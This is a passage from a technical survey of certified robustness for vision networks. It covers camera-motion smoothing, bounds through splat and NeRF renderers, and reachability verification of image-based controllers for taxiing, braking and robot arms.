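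The vote is hard to run in practice because a robot has only one picture, taken from its camera's current pose, and needs many more from random poses around it. It could render them from the point cloud if it knew its own pose, or it could move the camera. Hu and colleagues tried moving the camera, using a robot arm that had a camera in its hand and had to recognize six objects. With movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees, a vote over ten photographs was right 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points more often than the network alone.

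They computed no certificates for the arm, and ten photographs would have been too few to certify the full 1.25 cm. Even if all ten received the same answer, they would certify only about 0.33σ at 99% confidence, or 2 mm with their σ of 0.625 cm. Certifying the full distance would take just over 200 photographs, all with the same answer. A certificate based on real photographs would need no reconstruction, however, because movements of a real camera also combine exactly. It would cover the actual scene, provided the arm moved accurately and nothing else changed while it took the photographs.

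### Pixel noise in place of camera movement

A follow-up paper, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), removes the need for "camera shaking". It uses TSS's approach to rotation, with closely spaced camera poses instead of angles. The deployed system then adds noise to the one picture it receives, and needs neither the point cloud nor extra photographs.

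The proof that the certified balls cover the gaps between poses relies on the fact that each pixel in a rendered point cloud shows one point at a time. As the camera moves, a pixel's colour stays constant and then jumps. If two neighbouring poses are close enough, each pixel jumps at most once between them, so each pixel of an in-between image matches the same pixel in one of the two neighbouring images. If the neighbouring images are an l2 distance d apart, the squared distances from the in-between image to the two of them add up to d². The nearer one is then at most d/√2 away, and d/√2 must be less than the certified radius.

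For forward and backward movement of up to 10 mm, the method needs about 3,500 pictures, one every 0.006 mm. Camera motion smoothing needed 10,000 random pictures in the same comparison. Calculating the spacing from a limit on how fast points move across the picture takes less computation, but raises the number of pictures to 5,100.

A third version needs only the points visible from one pose, which a depth camera can supply, and uses 5,900 pictures. It assumes that every unseen point stays behind some visible point that projects to nearly the same place. The assumption fails when a hidden surface comes into view, like the one behind the sign in the opening example.

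The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the abstract is a share of what the older method, camera motion smoothing, achieved. For movements of up to 10 mm, the new method certified 39.2% of pictures and the older one 49.1%. At 20 mm, the figures were 30.0% and 47.5%. Without its denoising model, the new method certified 22.3% at 10 mm. The comparison also puts the older method at a disadvantage, because both methods used the same base networks, trained for pixel noise. With networks trained on camera movement, the older method had certified 81.7% over a range ten times as wide.

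Hu and colleagues use the number of rendered pictures as their measure of computation. If each of 3,500 pictures gets a full vote of 10,000 noisy copies, certification takes 35 million runs of the network, compared with 10,000 for the older method. Stopping votes early, as TSS does, would avoid many of these runs. The main advantage of pixel noise is therefore that the deployed system can run the vote.

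Another paper from 2023, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, gives a deterministic certificate. It also renders the point cloud at densely spaced poses, but then fits linear bounds to each pixel's value and passes them to a standard verifier. The paper reports that this takes less computation than smoothing when the movements are small. The movements are very small in the MetaRoom benchmark from the 2025 verification contest, which Kaulen and colleagues describe. A typical task is to certify movements of up to 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, for networks with four or six convolutional layers and pictures of 56 by 32 pixels. If the scene is 2.8 metres away, moving the camera forward by 0.01 mm shifts a detail at the edge of such a picture by about a ten-thousandth of a pixel.

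### Bounding every step of a renderer

Two newer scene representations produce much more realistic pictures than point clouds, and software can learn both from ordinary photographs. A Gaussian splat scene consists of thousands of soft blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and an opacity. In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues compute limits on every pixel that either kind of scene can produce when the camera pose varies over a range.

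For splats, the renderer computes a pixel in four steps. It converts each blob's position and shape to the camera's coordinates, then flattens the blob onto the image plane. Next it computes how strongly the blob covers the pixel,

a = o × exp(−q/2),

where o is the blob's opacity and q is the squared distance from the pixel to the blob's centre, measured relative to the blob's width in that direction. Finally, it sorts the blobs from front to back and blends their colours c:

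pixel colour = a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂c₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃c₃ + …

Each factor 1 − a is the share of light that passes through a blob in front. A NeRF uses the same blending formula, but its terms come from points spaced along the pixel's line of sight.

Ji and colleagues start from a range of camera poses and propagate linear bounds through these steps, as a verifier does through the layers of a network. The bounding method CROWN can handle most of the arithmetic, but three operations needed new techniques.

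Calculating q requires the inverse of the matrix that describes the flattened blob's shape. The textbook formula divides by the determinant, and if the determinant is uncertain and could be near zero, the result could be almost anything. Ji and colleagues instead invert one fixed matrix near the middle of the range and correct for the difference with a series. For ordinary numbers, the series is

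1/(1 − d) = 1 + d + d² + …

If d is at most 0.2 in size, the terms after d² add up to no more than 0.2³/0.8 = 0.01, so the division affects only this remainder. In their example with a 2-by-2 matrix, the bounds are 1.22 wide with the textbook formula and 0.70 with the series, while random sampling finds a spread of 0.66. Very flat blobs remain a problem because their determinant is close to zero. In *Abstract Rendering*, an earlier version of the method that covers only splats, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) found it critical to adjust such blobs before computing bounds.

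Sorting is harder because an uncertain camera pose makes the depths uncertain. For example, two white blobs might cover a pixel with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, with the second always one metre behind the first. The pixel's brightness is then always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the first blob's depth is known only to within a metre either way, the two depth intervals overlap, so a method that treats them separately has to allow either order. It then allows any strength from 0.5 to 0.8 at each place in the sorted list, which gives brightness limits of 0.6 and 1.2, even though pure white is 1.

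Ji and colleagues replace sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs. A blob dims another only if it is in front of it, which depends on the difference between their depths. In the example, this difference is always one metre because the uncertain part cancels, as the shared brightness offset did earlier, so the method gets exactly 0.9. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of blobs.

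In the blending formula, the same strength a appears in many terms. Bounding each term separately lets a be high in one and low in another. Working from back to front avoids this:

new colour = a × c + (1 − a) × colour so far.

In an example with five points whose strengths are each uncertain by 0.1, the separate bounds are 0.780 and 1.029, and the back-to-front bounds are 0.826 and 0.926. Ten thousand random trials gave values from 0.831 to 0.922. The back-to-front bounds only work if the order of the points is fixed. The order is always fixed for a NeRF, and for splats it stays fixed when the camera moves without turning. When the camera turns, the order of the splats can change, so the method has to use the looser formula.

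### How tight the bounds are

The table shows the average gap between each pixel's upper and lower limits, measured as a distance between colours. The largest possible gap, from black to white, is 1.73. The last column shows the gap among sampled pictures, and the true gap is at least that large.

| Scene | Camera movement | Picture | Splats | NeRF | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer, 43,543 blobs | Yaw over 5.7° | 80 × 80 | 0.51, in 22 min | 0.40, in 25 min | 0.22 |
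| Street with trees, 113,368 blobs | 2 m | 72 × 72 | 0.27, in 4 min | 0.23, in 5 min | 0.06 |
| Street with trees, 113,368 blobs | 10 m | 72 × 72 | 0.47, in 24 min | 0.36, in 28 min | 0.18 |
| Garden, 524,407 blobs | 0.5 m | 100 × 100 | 0.53, in 20 min | 0.37, in 11 min | 0.34 |
| Airport, 617,371 blobs | Roll over 1.7° | 160 × 160 | 0.59, in 30 min | 0.51, in 43 min | 0.22 |

The bounds for splats are 1.6 to 4.5 times as wide as the sampled range, which is hard to reconcile with the over-approximation error of "up to 3%" in the abstract. In the airport row, after a roll of less than two degrees, the limits on an average pixel span a third of the range from black to white. Few classifiers could give the same answer for every picture within those limits. Ji and colleagues therefore split the camera's path into very short pieces before they certify a network.

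In their main test, a camera moves in a full circle around an object. The circle is split into pieces, and CROWN uses the pixel bounds for each piece to check a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The sampled column shows the share of pieces where the network classified sampled images correctly.

| Object | Pieces | Right when sampled | Certified | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 |
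| Car, splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 |
| Truck, splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 |
| Airplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 |

For the truck, the network made mistakes on over a quarter of the circle, and the bounds were too loose to determine whether it was correct on another 40%. The NeRF rows use different camera heights and distances, so they do not show which representation is better. The bounds are loose partly because the method bounds each pixel separately, which allows neighbouring pixels to vary in ways that no camera movement would produce.

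The proof covers a full circle around the airplane, but only at one exact distance and height, so it doesn't cover a camera 1 cm higher. Each piece of the circle spans 0.006 degrees, or 4 mm of the camera's path. If height needed equally fine steps, covering a band 10 cm tall would take 25 circles, or about 20 days of computation, and the pose has four more numbers to cover.

The same approach also works for networks that estimate pose or detect objects. Ji and colleagues tested a pose estimator, which had to stay within 20% of the true position, while the camera moved in a straight line. For a 6-metre path near the splat airplane, they certified 23.3% of the pieces, while sampling found no error on 52.4%. For a 2-metre path near the NeRF truck, they certified 70.0%, compared with 75.1% by sampling. For an object detector on a 6-metre path near the airplane, they certified 51.4%, compared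 with 81.5% by sampling. The detector's certificate shows only that some box has a confidence above a threshold, not that the box is in the right place.

The method can also vary the scene instead of the camera. Ji and colleagues computed pixel limits for trees that move or become more transparent, and for changes in the hue or saturation of a whole NeRF scene. For the toy bulldozer, the hue limits were close to the sampled range, with gaps of 0.17 and 0.14. Ji and colleagues did not certify a network against any of these changes.

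### What the reconstruction leaves out

All these certificates hold for pictures of the reconstruction, and Ji and colleagues list its accuracy as an assumption. They measured this accuracy by comparing rendered pictures with reference pictures from the same poses, and reported the error on a logarithmic scale. Converted to pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical error is 0.04 for the splat airplane and 0.11 for the airport.

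An error of 0.04 is about ten steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Most pixels barely change over a 4 mm piece of path, so the certified limits are probably much narrower than ten steps, and a real photograph would fall outside them. One could widen every limit by the size of the error, but few networks can pass a check that lets every pixel vary by ten steps unless they were trained for it. Passing that check would still not be a proof, because 0.04 is an average over pixels and pictures, and the errors at a particular edge can be much larger.

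Reflections cause errors that more photographs cannot remove. In a point cloud, a point has the same colour from every direction, but the highlight on a wine bottle slides along the glass as the camera moves. Hu and colleagues gave the walls, floor, window and table in MetaRoom a rough texture "to avoid reflections". Splats can store colours that depend on the viewing direction, but Ji and colleagues give each one a single colour for simplicity. A NeRF accounts for viewing direction, so it can reproduce highlights, at least from directions similar to those in its training photographs.

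The reconstruction also fixes the lighting. Shadows become part of the ground's colour and stay where they were in the photographs, so every camera pose shows the scene at the same hour and in the same weather. Changing the hue of all points cannot move a shadow or turn on a headlight. Covering both morning and afternoon would require a separate reconstruction for each, and the certificates would still not cover the hours between.

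A certificate also applies only to the reconstructed scene. The car results cover one model of car on one background, and another car needs a new reconstruction and another 15 hours. This may be acceptable for a robot that works in one room or an aircraft that uses a few known runways, but a car on public roads constantly encounters scenes that nobody has reconstructed. Hu and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that they had no real-world validation, particularly for driving, because no suitable outdoor dataset existed.

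### Working backward from a picture to a pose

If the camera can see an object whose exact shape is known, such as a stop sign or standard runway markings, there is no need to reconstruct the rest of the scene. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use such an object to find out where the camera is. Their method, which does not use a neural network, takes a picture and returns a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true one.

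For example, suppose a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels faces a marking 20 metres wide. From z metres away, the marking appears 250 × 20/z pixels wide. If it measures 50 pixels in the picture, give or take one for rounding, then z must be between 5,000/51 and 5,000/49, or about 98 and 102 metres. The full method finds such ranges for all six pose numbers at once.

Before the system is in use, it divides the possible poses into boxes, each defined by a range for every number in the pose. For each box, it computes an outline that contains every pixel the object could cover from any pose in the box. When a picture arrives, the system discards each box whose outline does not contain the object in the picture. In the remaining boxes, each corner of the object must lie in one of the lit pixels, and its position is a linear function of the pose plus a bounded error. Each corner therefore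 rules out some of the poses in a box, and the system returns the poses that remain.

Ladner and colleagues simulated a landing aircraft at 100 random poses for each of three runway markings. The returned set of poses contained the true pose every time. For the runway marking 30, the set covered 0.16% of the pose space on average and took 2.8 seconds to compute, after nearly two hours of preparation. They also recorded 138 real pictures of a road sign and measured the true poses with a motion-capture system. Every set again contained the true pose. The sets averaged 1.17% of the pose space with basic noise removal and 5.54% without it.

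These percentages make the answers look more precise than they are, because the space has six dimensions. If the uncertainty were spread evenly, 0.16% of the volume would leave each number uncertain over 34% of its range, since 0.34 to the sixth power is about 0.0016. For the road sign, each number would be uncertain over nearly half its range. The real sets are uneven and are tighter when the camera is close, but they may be too wide for a controller that depends on the distance to the runway.

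Unlike certificates for clean test pictures, this guarantee applies to whatever picture the system receives, without any knowledge of an original. It depends less on colour and light because Ladner and colleagues use an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness and is good at detecting edges. The method can also account for some uncertainty about the object's dimensions and the camera's focal length.

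However, the method assumes that the object is clearly visible and that noise never erases a pixel along the object's edges. In the sign test, noise may change up to 1% of the other pixels, a limit that Ladner and colleagues chose by looking at their recordings. Fog or a branch in front of the sign could break these assumptions. The method would then discard the box that contains the true pose, and the set it returns could be wrong.

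## From single images to a control loop: braking, taxiing and simple control tasks

An automatic braking system may receive twenty pictures a second, and each action it takes changes what the next picture shows. Engineers call this a closed loop. A certificate for one picture limits one action, but whether the car stops in time depends on all the actions together.

### When certificates for single images add up

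In the simplest case, the controller picks from a short list of actions. Mountain car, a standard test problem, has three: push left, push right or do nothing. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill, so the car has to swing back and forth to gather speed.

Suppose we run the controller once with unchanged images and record the path. For each image along it, we then certify that the controller picks the same action under any brightness offset up to 0.1. If the car starts again from the same state with offsets in this range, the first certificate guarantees the same first action. If the dynamics are deterministic, that action leads to the same next state, where the second certificate applies. By induction, the whole path is unchanged, even if the offset varies from one image to the next.

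This argument covers only one starting state. If the car starts slightly further left, its camera takes different images, and none of the certificates applies to them. A single uncertified image also invalidates the argument, although the system may still be safe. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) points out that the same prediction error is far more dangerous for a fast drone near a wall than in an empty hallway.

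Brakes and steering take a continuous range of values, and a certificate can only limit how far the value moves. Suppose that altered images can shift the state by at most d in each step, and that the dynamics multiply any existing deviation by 1.1. After 50 steps, the deviation can reach

d × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁴⁹) = d × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 1,164d.

An error of one millimetre per step can therefore grow to more than a metre. If the controller instead corrects deviations, multiplying them by 0.9 at each step, the total never exceeds 10d. In both cases, the limit d must also hold for images seen from the shifted states, so certifying only the images along the original path is not enough.

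When certificates are based on sampling, the risk of a false one also accumulates over successive images. If each certificate has a failure probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate among 500 images, or 25 seconds of driving at twenty images per second, can be as high as 0.5. Lowering each certificate's failure probability to 0.000002 keeps that chance to at most 0.001, and a unanimous vote then needs only about 190 copies instead of 100 to support the same bound on p.

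### Following a set of states

A verifier can also follow a set of states instead of one path. It starts from a range, such as all distances between 20 and 21 metres and all speeds between 5 and 5.2 metres per second. It then computes bounds that contain every image the camera could take from those states, every action the controller could choose and every state that could come next. Repeating this from the new set of states gives bounds on the reachable states at each step. If none of these bounds include a crash, the system is safe over those steps from every start in the range.

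This requires a camera model that gives the image for each state. For a runway, the model can come from geometry. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, uses perspective camera equations to relate an aircraft's position to the image its landing controller receives. Estornell and colleagues note that this approach handles only one kind of change, a rotation combined with a shift.

Their own method gives each moving part of the picture a separate transformation, which depends on the system's state. One of their test systems is Acrobot, which has two arms linked end to end. The first arm's picture rotates by the angle θ₁. The second arm's picture rotates by θ₂ and also moves with the tip of the first arm, by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length in pixels. Each arm has a mask, with a value of 1 where the arm covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The method rotates and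 shifts the mask with the arm and then pastes the arm over whatever lies behind it:

new pixel = mask × arm + (1 − mask) × pixel behind.

DeepG computes linear bounds for each arm and each mask. The bounding method CROWN propagates these bounds through the pasting step and the controller. The dynamics then give a box that contains every possible next state, and the next time step starts from that box.

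Estornell and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, CartPole (a cart that balances a pole) and Pendulum. The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The computed boxes stayed informative for several steps, while earlier methods could not compute even one step for CartPole or Acrobot. At the largest image size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot.

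The gap between the boxes and simulated states grew with every step. It grew fastest for Acrobot with the largest images, and the boxes were wider for the second arm than for the first. Larger images may be harder to bound, but each image size had its own controller, so differences in the controllers' behavior may also have contributed. The experiments measure the size of the reachable sets and do not prove that a controller completes its task, such as keeping the pole upright. The method also needs a scene that divides neatly into moving parts, so it suits simulated tasks better than street scenes.

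### A learned camera for a taxiing aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, from which a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

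A generative adversarial network (GAN) replaced the camera. In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while a generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. This generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers for anything else that varies, and outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs instead of the 128 pixels.

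The training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The latents mainly represent the aircraft's position along this stretch, which determines details such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all latent values. The dynamics then gave a range of next states, and every cell that overlapped this range counted as reachable. A cell is safe if no chain of reachable cells leads from it off the runway.

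The proof covers almost every start on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. It is inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outward. For starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks for 16 seconds and then stops changing, so this part of the proof has no time limit. The controller's corrections outweigh the errors the method adds at each step.

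In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified two sources of these errors. The first arises within a single step, when the ranges of position and movement are computed separately and then combined. Suppose a vehicle is between 0 and 1 metre to the right of the line and always moves left by half its distance from the line. Its next position is between 0 and 0.5 metres, but combining the separate ranges gives −0.5 to 1 metre. Cai and colleagues avoid this by attaching the dynamics to the network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly.

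The second error comes from rounding the reachable set outward to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues join two or three steps into one larger network and round only after the last of them. For the taxiing aircraft, the final reachable set had 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the dynamics attached and 240 with two steps joined as well.

Adding the dynamics was difficult because the heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle. The verifier's first rough bounds on that angle extended past 90 degrees, the point at which the tangent becomes infinite, so the calculation failed. Cai and colleagues switched to an exact analysis of the network, which is feasible only for networks of moderate size.

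Chakraborty and Bansal examined the same task without a learned camera. They took pictures from the flight simulator at about a million combinations of position and heading, ran a vision network on each and computed from which states the aircraft would leave the runway. The result between grid points is an approximation, so this is not a proof. But the method uses detailed colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, and it can separate the network's mistakes from the limits of steering. The vision-based controller failed from more states than one given the aircraft's exact position, especially near the runway's edges. When the aircraft points outward there, little of the runway is in view, and the network misjudges the aircraft's position. Katz and colleagues had suggested that the aircraft in their inconclusive cases lacks the time to turn. Given the simulator results, poor vision may also contribute,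 although the two groups tested different networks.

### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder task, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle and must stop before hitting it. The state consists of the distance (0 to 60 metres) and the speed (0 to 30 metres per second). They divided this space into a 100 by 100 grid, with each cell covering 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The controller sets the brakes twenty times a second, using 32 by 32 pixel images generated by a GAN with four latents.

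When it analysed one step at a time, the method could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. In 0.05 seconds, a car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 cm. Its reachable set extends just past the edge of its cell, so rounding marks the whole neighbouring cell as reachable. This repeats at each step, and after 100 steps, or five seconds, the marked cells stretch all the way to the obstacle.

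Joining three steps reduced the rounding enough to verify 2,669 cells. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 undecided. Setting the brakes less often also helped, because the car then moves further between roundings. When the brakes were set ten times a second, 7.4% of cells remained undecided, although the controller performed slightly worse.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved all 10,000 cells at the original rate, using the same GAN. Their procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for crashes. If it finds none, it computes boxes around the reachable states, step by step, and splits the cell when the boxes become too loose. It also works backward from a crash to find the states that could still lead to one. If the boxes avoid those states at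 some intermediate step, the cell is safe. This backward analysis settled 3,774 cells. Joining steps, which had helped Cai and colleagues, settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. A likely reason is that joining steps mainly reduces rounding, and the new procedure does not round its boxes to the grid.

| Camera model and method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
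| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues, one step | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues, two steps joined | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues, three steps joined | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A resolved cell is either verified, meaning there is a proof that the car stops in time from every state in the cell, or falsified, meaning a simulated car crashes from at least one of them. Other states in a falsified cell may still be safe. On the grey benchmark, about 65% of cells are verified and 35% are falsified.

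Most of the falsified cells would be falsified under any controller. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so the car needs about 26 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. By this calculation, roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a state from which no controller could avoid a crash. That leaves fewer than 200 falsified cells in which better braking might have helped.

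The grey benchmark took 1,043 hours on an H100 graphics processor, almost all of it for the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. The colour benchmark had taken 550 hours when Akinwande and colleagues reported their results. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of its 1,825 unresolved cells, and they estimate finishing would take about 3,600 hours in total.

For the colour benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the controller's original vision network, which uses attention, with a smaller convolutional one. In a ten-hour test, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network estimated distances much more accurately, with an average error of 17 cm compared with 38 cm for the convolutional network. The verification also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the researchers do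 not claim that their bounds remain valid under rounding errors.

### Which conditions the camera model covers

The grey GAN depicts the road poorly, reproducing the scene's average brightness but losing its structure. Akinwande and colleagues compared its images with frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, and found a root mean square error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison may understate the GAN's accuracy, because its training frames are unpublished and may have looked different from the ones used here. The proof covers values from −0.01 to 0.01 for each latent, but the latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather or light this range corresponds to.

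Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latents in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* by training a network that produces exactly one image for each state. During training, they gave extra weight to the pixels that affect the controller and penalized generated images that led it to a different action than the real images did.

They compared this model with a GAN on CartPole, mountain car, Pendulum and a braking task in CARLA. The model's images had 3 to 17 times less squared error than the GAN's. With this model, the verifier was also 1.9 to 69 times more precise in determining each system's safety margin, the amount by which the system meets or misses its requirement.

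A model with one image per state loses little on the three simple tasks, since the state almost completely determines the image. On a road, the same state can look very different in the morning and at dusk, and such a model leaves out this variation. Part of the gain in precision on the braking task may therefore come from proving a weaker guarantee. Geng and colleagues say that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting.

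They also measured how much of the excess width of the reachable sets came from the camera model and controller, and how much from the dynamics. For small sets of starting states, the camera model and controller caused 36% to 62% of the excess, depending on the task. For sets ten times as wide in each dimension, their share rose to between 83% and 96%. Better bounds on the dynamics alone would therefore help little for large sets.

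To reduce this looseness, they split a set along whichever state variable most affects the controller's later actions. On CartPole, the cart's speed changes every later image because it moves the cart, even though it does not appear in a single image and hardly affects whether the pole stays up in the short run. This rule left 8% of the starting states unsettled after 800 seconds, compared with 63% when they split according to the predicted safety margin. The proofs cover 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for CartPole and 2 seconds for braking.

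Akinwande and colleagues keep latents but have them represent physical quantities. Their colour model takes as input the car's distance and speed and one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 13,056 frames on 240 drives in one simulated town, with the sun at different heights, and trained the model on the frames from 150 of the drives. On frames from other drives in that town, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.19 for an earlier colour GAN with 135 times as many parameters.

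The proof for the colour benchmark therefore covers daylight at every height of the sun, but not night, rain, fog or the glare of headlights. Its coverage of daylight is also limited because the latent rescales and shifts whole channels of the image, so for a given distance and speed, the sun's altitude changes only the mix of a few fixed patterns. This can brighten a scene or fade a shadow, but it cannot move a shadow smoothly along the road.

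The sun's altitude may take any value in its range at every step, independently of the step before. A verified cell is therefore safe, within the model, under constant light, during a slow sunset, and even if the sun jumps from the horizon to its highest point within 0.05 seconds. The real sun can't move that fast, but light can change quickly, for example when a car drives out of a tunnel. Allowing arbitrary jumps means the verifier must also rule out crashes under impossible sequences of light, so it may fail to verify cells that are safe in any steady light. A simulated crash may also depend on such a sequence.

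### Testing the assumptions behind the camera model

All these proofs apply to a control loop that contains a model of the camera, not the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera. Geng and colleagues compared their braking car's behavior under the camera model with its behavior under frames from the simulator. Over 20 steps, the two differed by an average of 4.5% of the range of each state variable. This suggests a fairly good match, but an average does not bound the worst-case difference.

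Waite and colleagues describe an earlier project that verified controllers for a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The proofs held in simulation, but the real car crashed several times. Metallic surfaces had reflected some of the beams away, so the car perceived gaps where there were walls. Covering these surfaces greatly reduced the crashes. Waite and colleagues then added a learned model of the reflections to the simulated sensor. With an extra network to clean up the measurements, they could verify that the car navigates safely despite the reflections. They also verified a mountain car controller that works from images, under learned models of blur and contrast changes.

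In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test whether a model of perception still holds in a new environment. They divide the state space into tiles, place the system in each tile many times and record how far the vision network's estimates are from the truth. For each tile, this gives a range for the probability of each size of error, without a model of the images themselves. A model checker then computes how likely the system is to succeed under the least favourable probabilities within these ranges.

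They collect fresh data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the true error rates still lie within the old ranges. As a simplified example, suppose the original data put the share of accurate estimates in some tile between 60% and 80%, and every rate is considered equally plausible before the new data are collected. If 70 of 100 new estimates are accurate, the probability that the true rate is in this range is about 97%, compared with about 2% if only 50 are accurate.

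Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. When the environment was unchanged, the method gave a confidence of 65% to 78% that the model was valid. When they shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the confidence fell to zero. The agent's success rate dropped from 100% to about 50% at the smallest of these shifts and to 2.5% at a shift of 3 units. The method separated these cases clearly, but the test excluded smaller shifts, where a user would most need it, and which they could not conclusively label as inside or outside the model.

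The confidence figures are also medians over all tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. However, their theorem concerns the whole model, and the median can be good even if the model is wrong in almost half of the tiles. For the taxiing aircraft, these could include the tiles near the runway's edge, where Chakraborty and Bansal found most of the failures due to vision.

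Their second test was mountain car with noisy images. The car reaches the goal at 0.45 with a probability of at least 99.9% from a position of 0.2 and a speed of 0.07 per step, but at that speed the goal is only about four steps away. The method produces large models even for two state variables, which Peper and colleagues name as its main limitation. The test also needs the true state for every new image, so someone has to measure the actual position of the car or aircraft.

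## A robot arm whose camera has shifted

A robot arm often uses a camera on a fixed mount to view its workspace. A network called the policy turns the camera's pictures into movements. Heat, vibration or a knock can shift the mount slightly, and the policy then receives a different picture of the same scene. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that policies not given the camera's pose often infer it from a static background. This shortcut fails when the camera or the layout of the workspace shifts.

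Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much such a shift can change the arm's commands in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. They let the camera turn by up to 1 degree about each of three axes and move by up to 1 mm along each. The turn matters more because it shifts the view of an object one metre away by about 17 mm. They tested this on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The policy receives a picture from a fixed camera, the only one that shifts, and another from a camera on the wrist. It outputs the next ten steps of movement, each with three numbers for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

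### Why the sets bypass the image encoder

The largest part of such a policy is its image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features. Each layer of the encoder loosens the bounds that a verifier computes, so the final bounds are too loose to be useful.

Huang and colleagues compute their bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope contains all points of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with every β between −1 and 1,

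where c is the centre and each g is a fixed list of numbers. All the values in a layer share the same βs, so variation they have in common cancels. In the brightness example, the two pixels are 0.5 + 0.1β and 0.4 + 0.1β, and their difference is exactly 0.1.

A ReLU unit whose input can have either sign breaks this exactness. If the input is 0.1 + 0.2β, it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the true output lies between 0 and 0.3. The zonotope method replaces the kink with a sloping band and adds a new β′ for the band's thickness:

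output = 0.1125 + 0.15β + 0.0375β′.

This ranges from −0.075 to 0.3, which is 25% wider than the true range. If each of 17 layers widened the set by 25%, the result would be 44 times too wide. The actual growth depends on the weights, but Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, also say that the accumulation of these errors limits such methods on large networks. Brückner and Lomuscio verified a ResNet18 against blur, but on tiny images and by splitting a single parameter, whereas a camera pose has six.

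Huang and colleagues also use ResNet18 as the encoder, but they freeze it and never pass a set through it. A linear layer compresses the 1,024 features of the two pictures into 32 numbers. They define the set as a box around these numbers, letting each vary by up to 0.24 in either direction, and pass it through the small network that turns the numbers into movements.

To choose the size of the box, they compared normal and shifted pictures of 180 recorded states and measured the largest change in any of the 32 numbers. The 95th percentile of these changes was 0.24. The box is therefore an estimate, and some camera shifts produce changes outside it. In the main experiment, it contained all the changes for 76% to 100% of the test starts, depending on the random poses they drew.

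The compression was necessary. When Huang and colleagues applied the same training directly to the 1,024 features, the sets became small, but the best version completed the task in only about half of its runs. Versions with stricter limits never completed it.

### Training the policy to shrink the set

Koller and colleagues introduced set-based training, which makes the size of the output set part of what training minimizes. Huang and colleagues apply it to the small network, with the loss

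imitation loss + λ × max(0, width − target).

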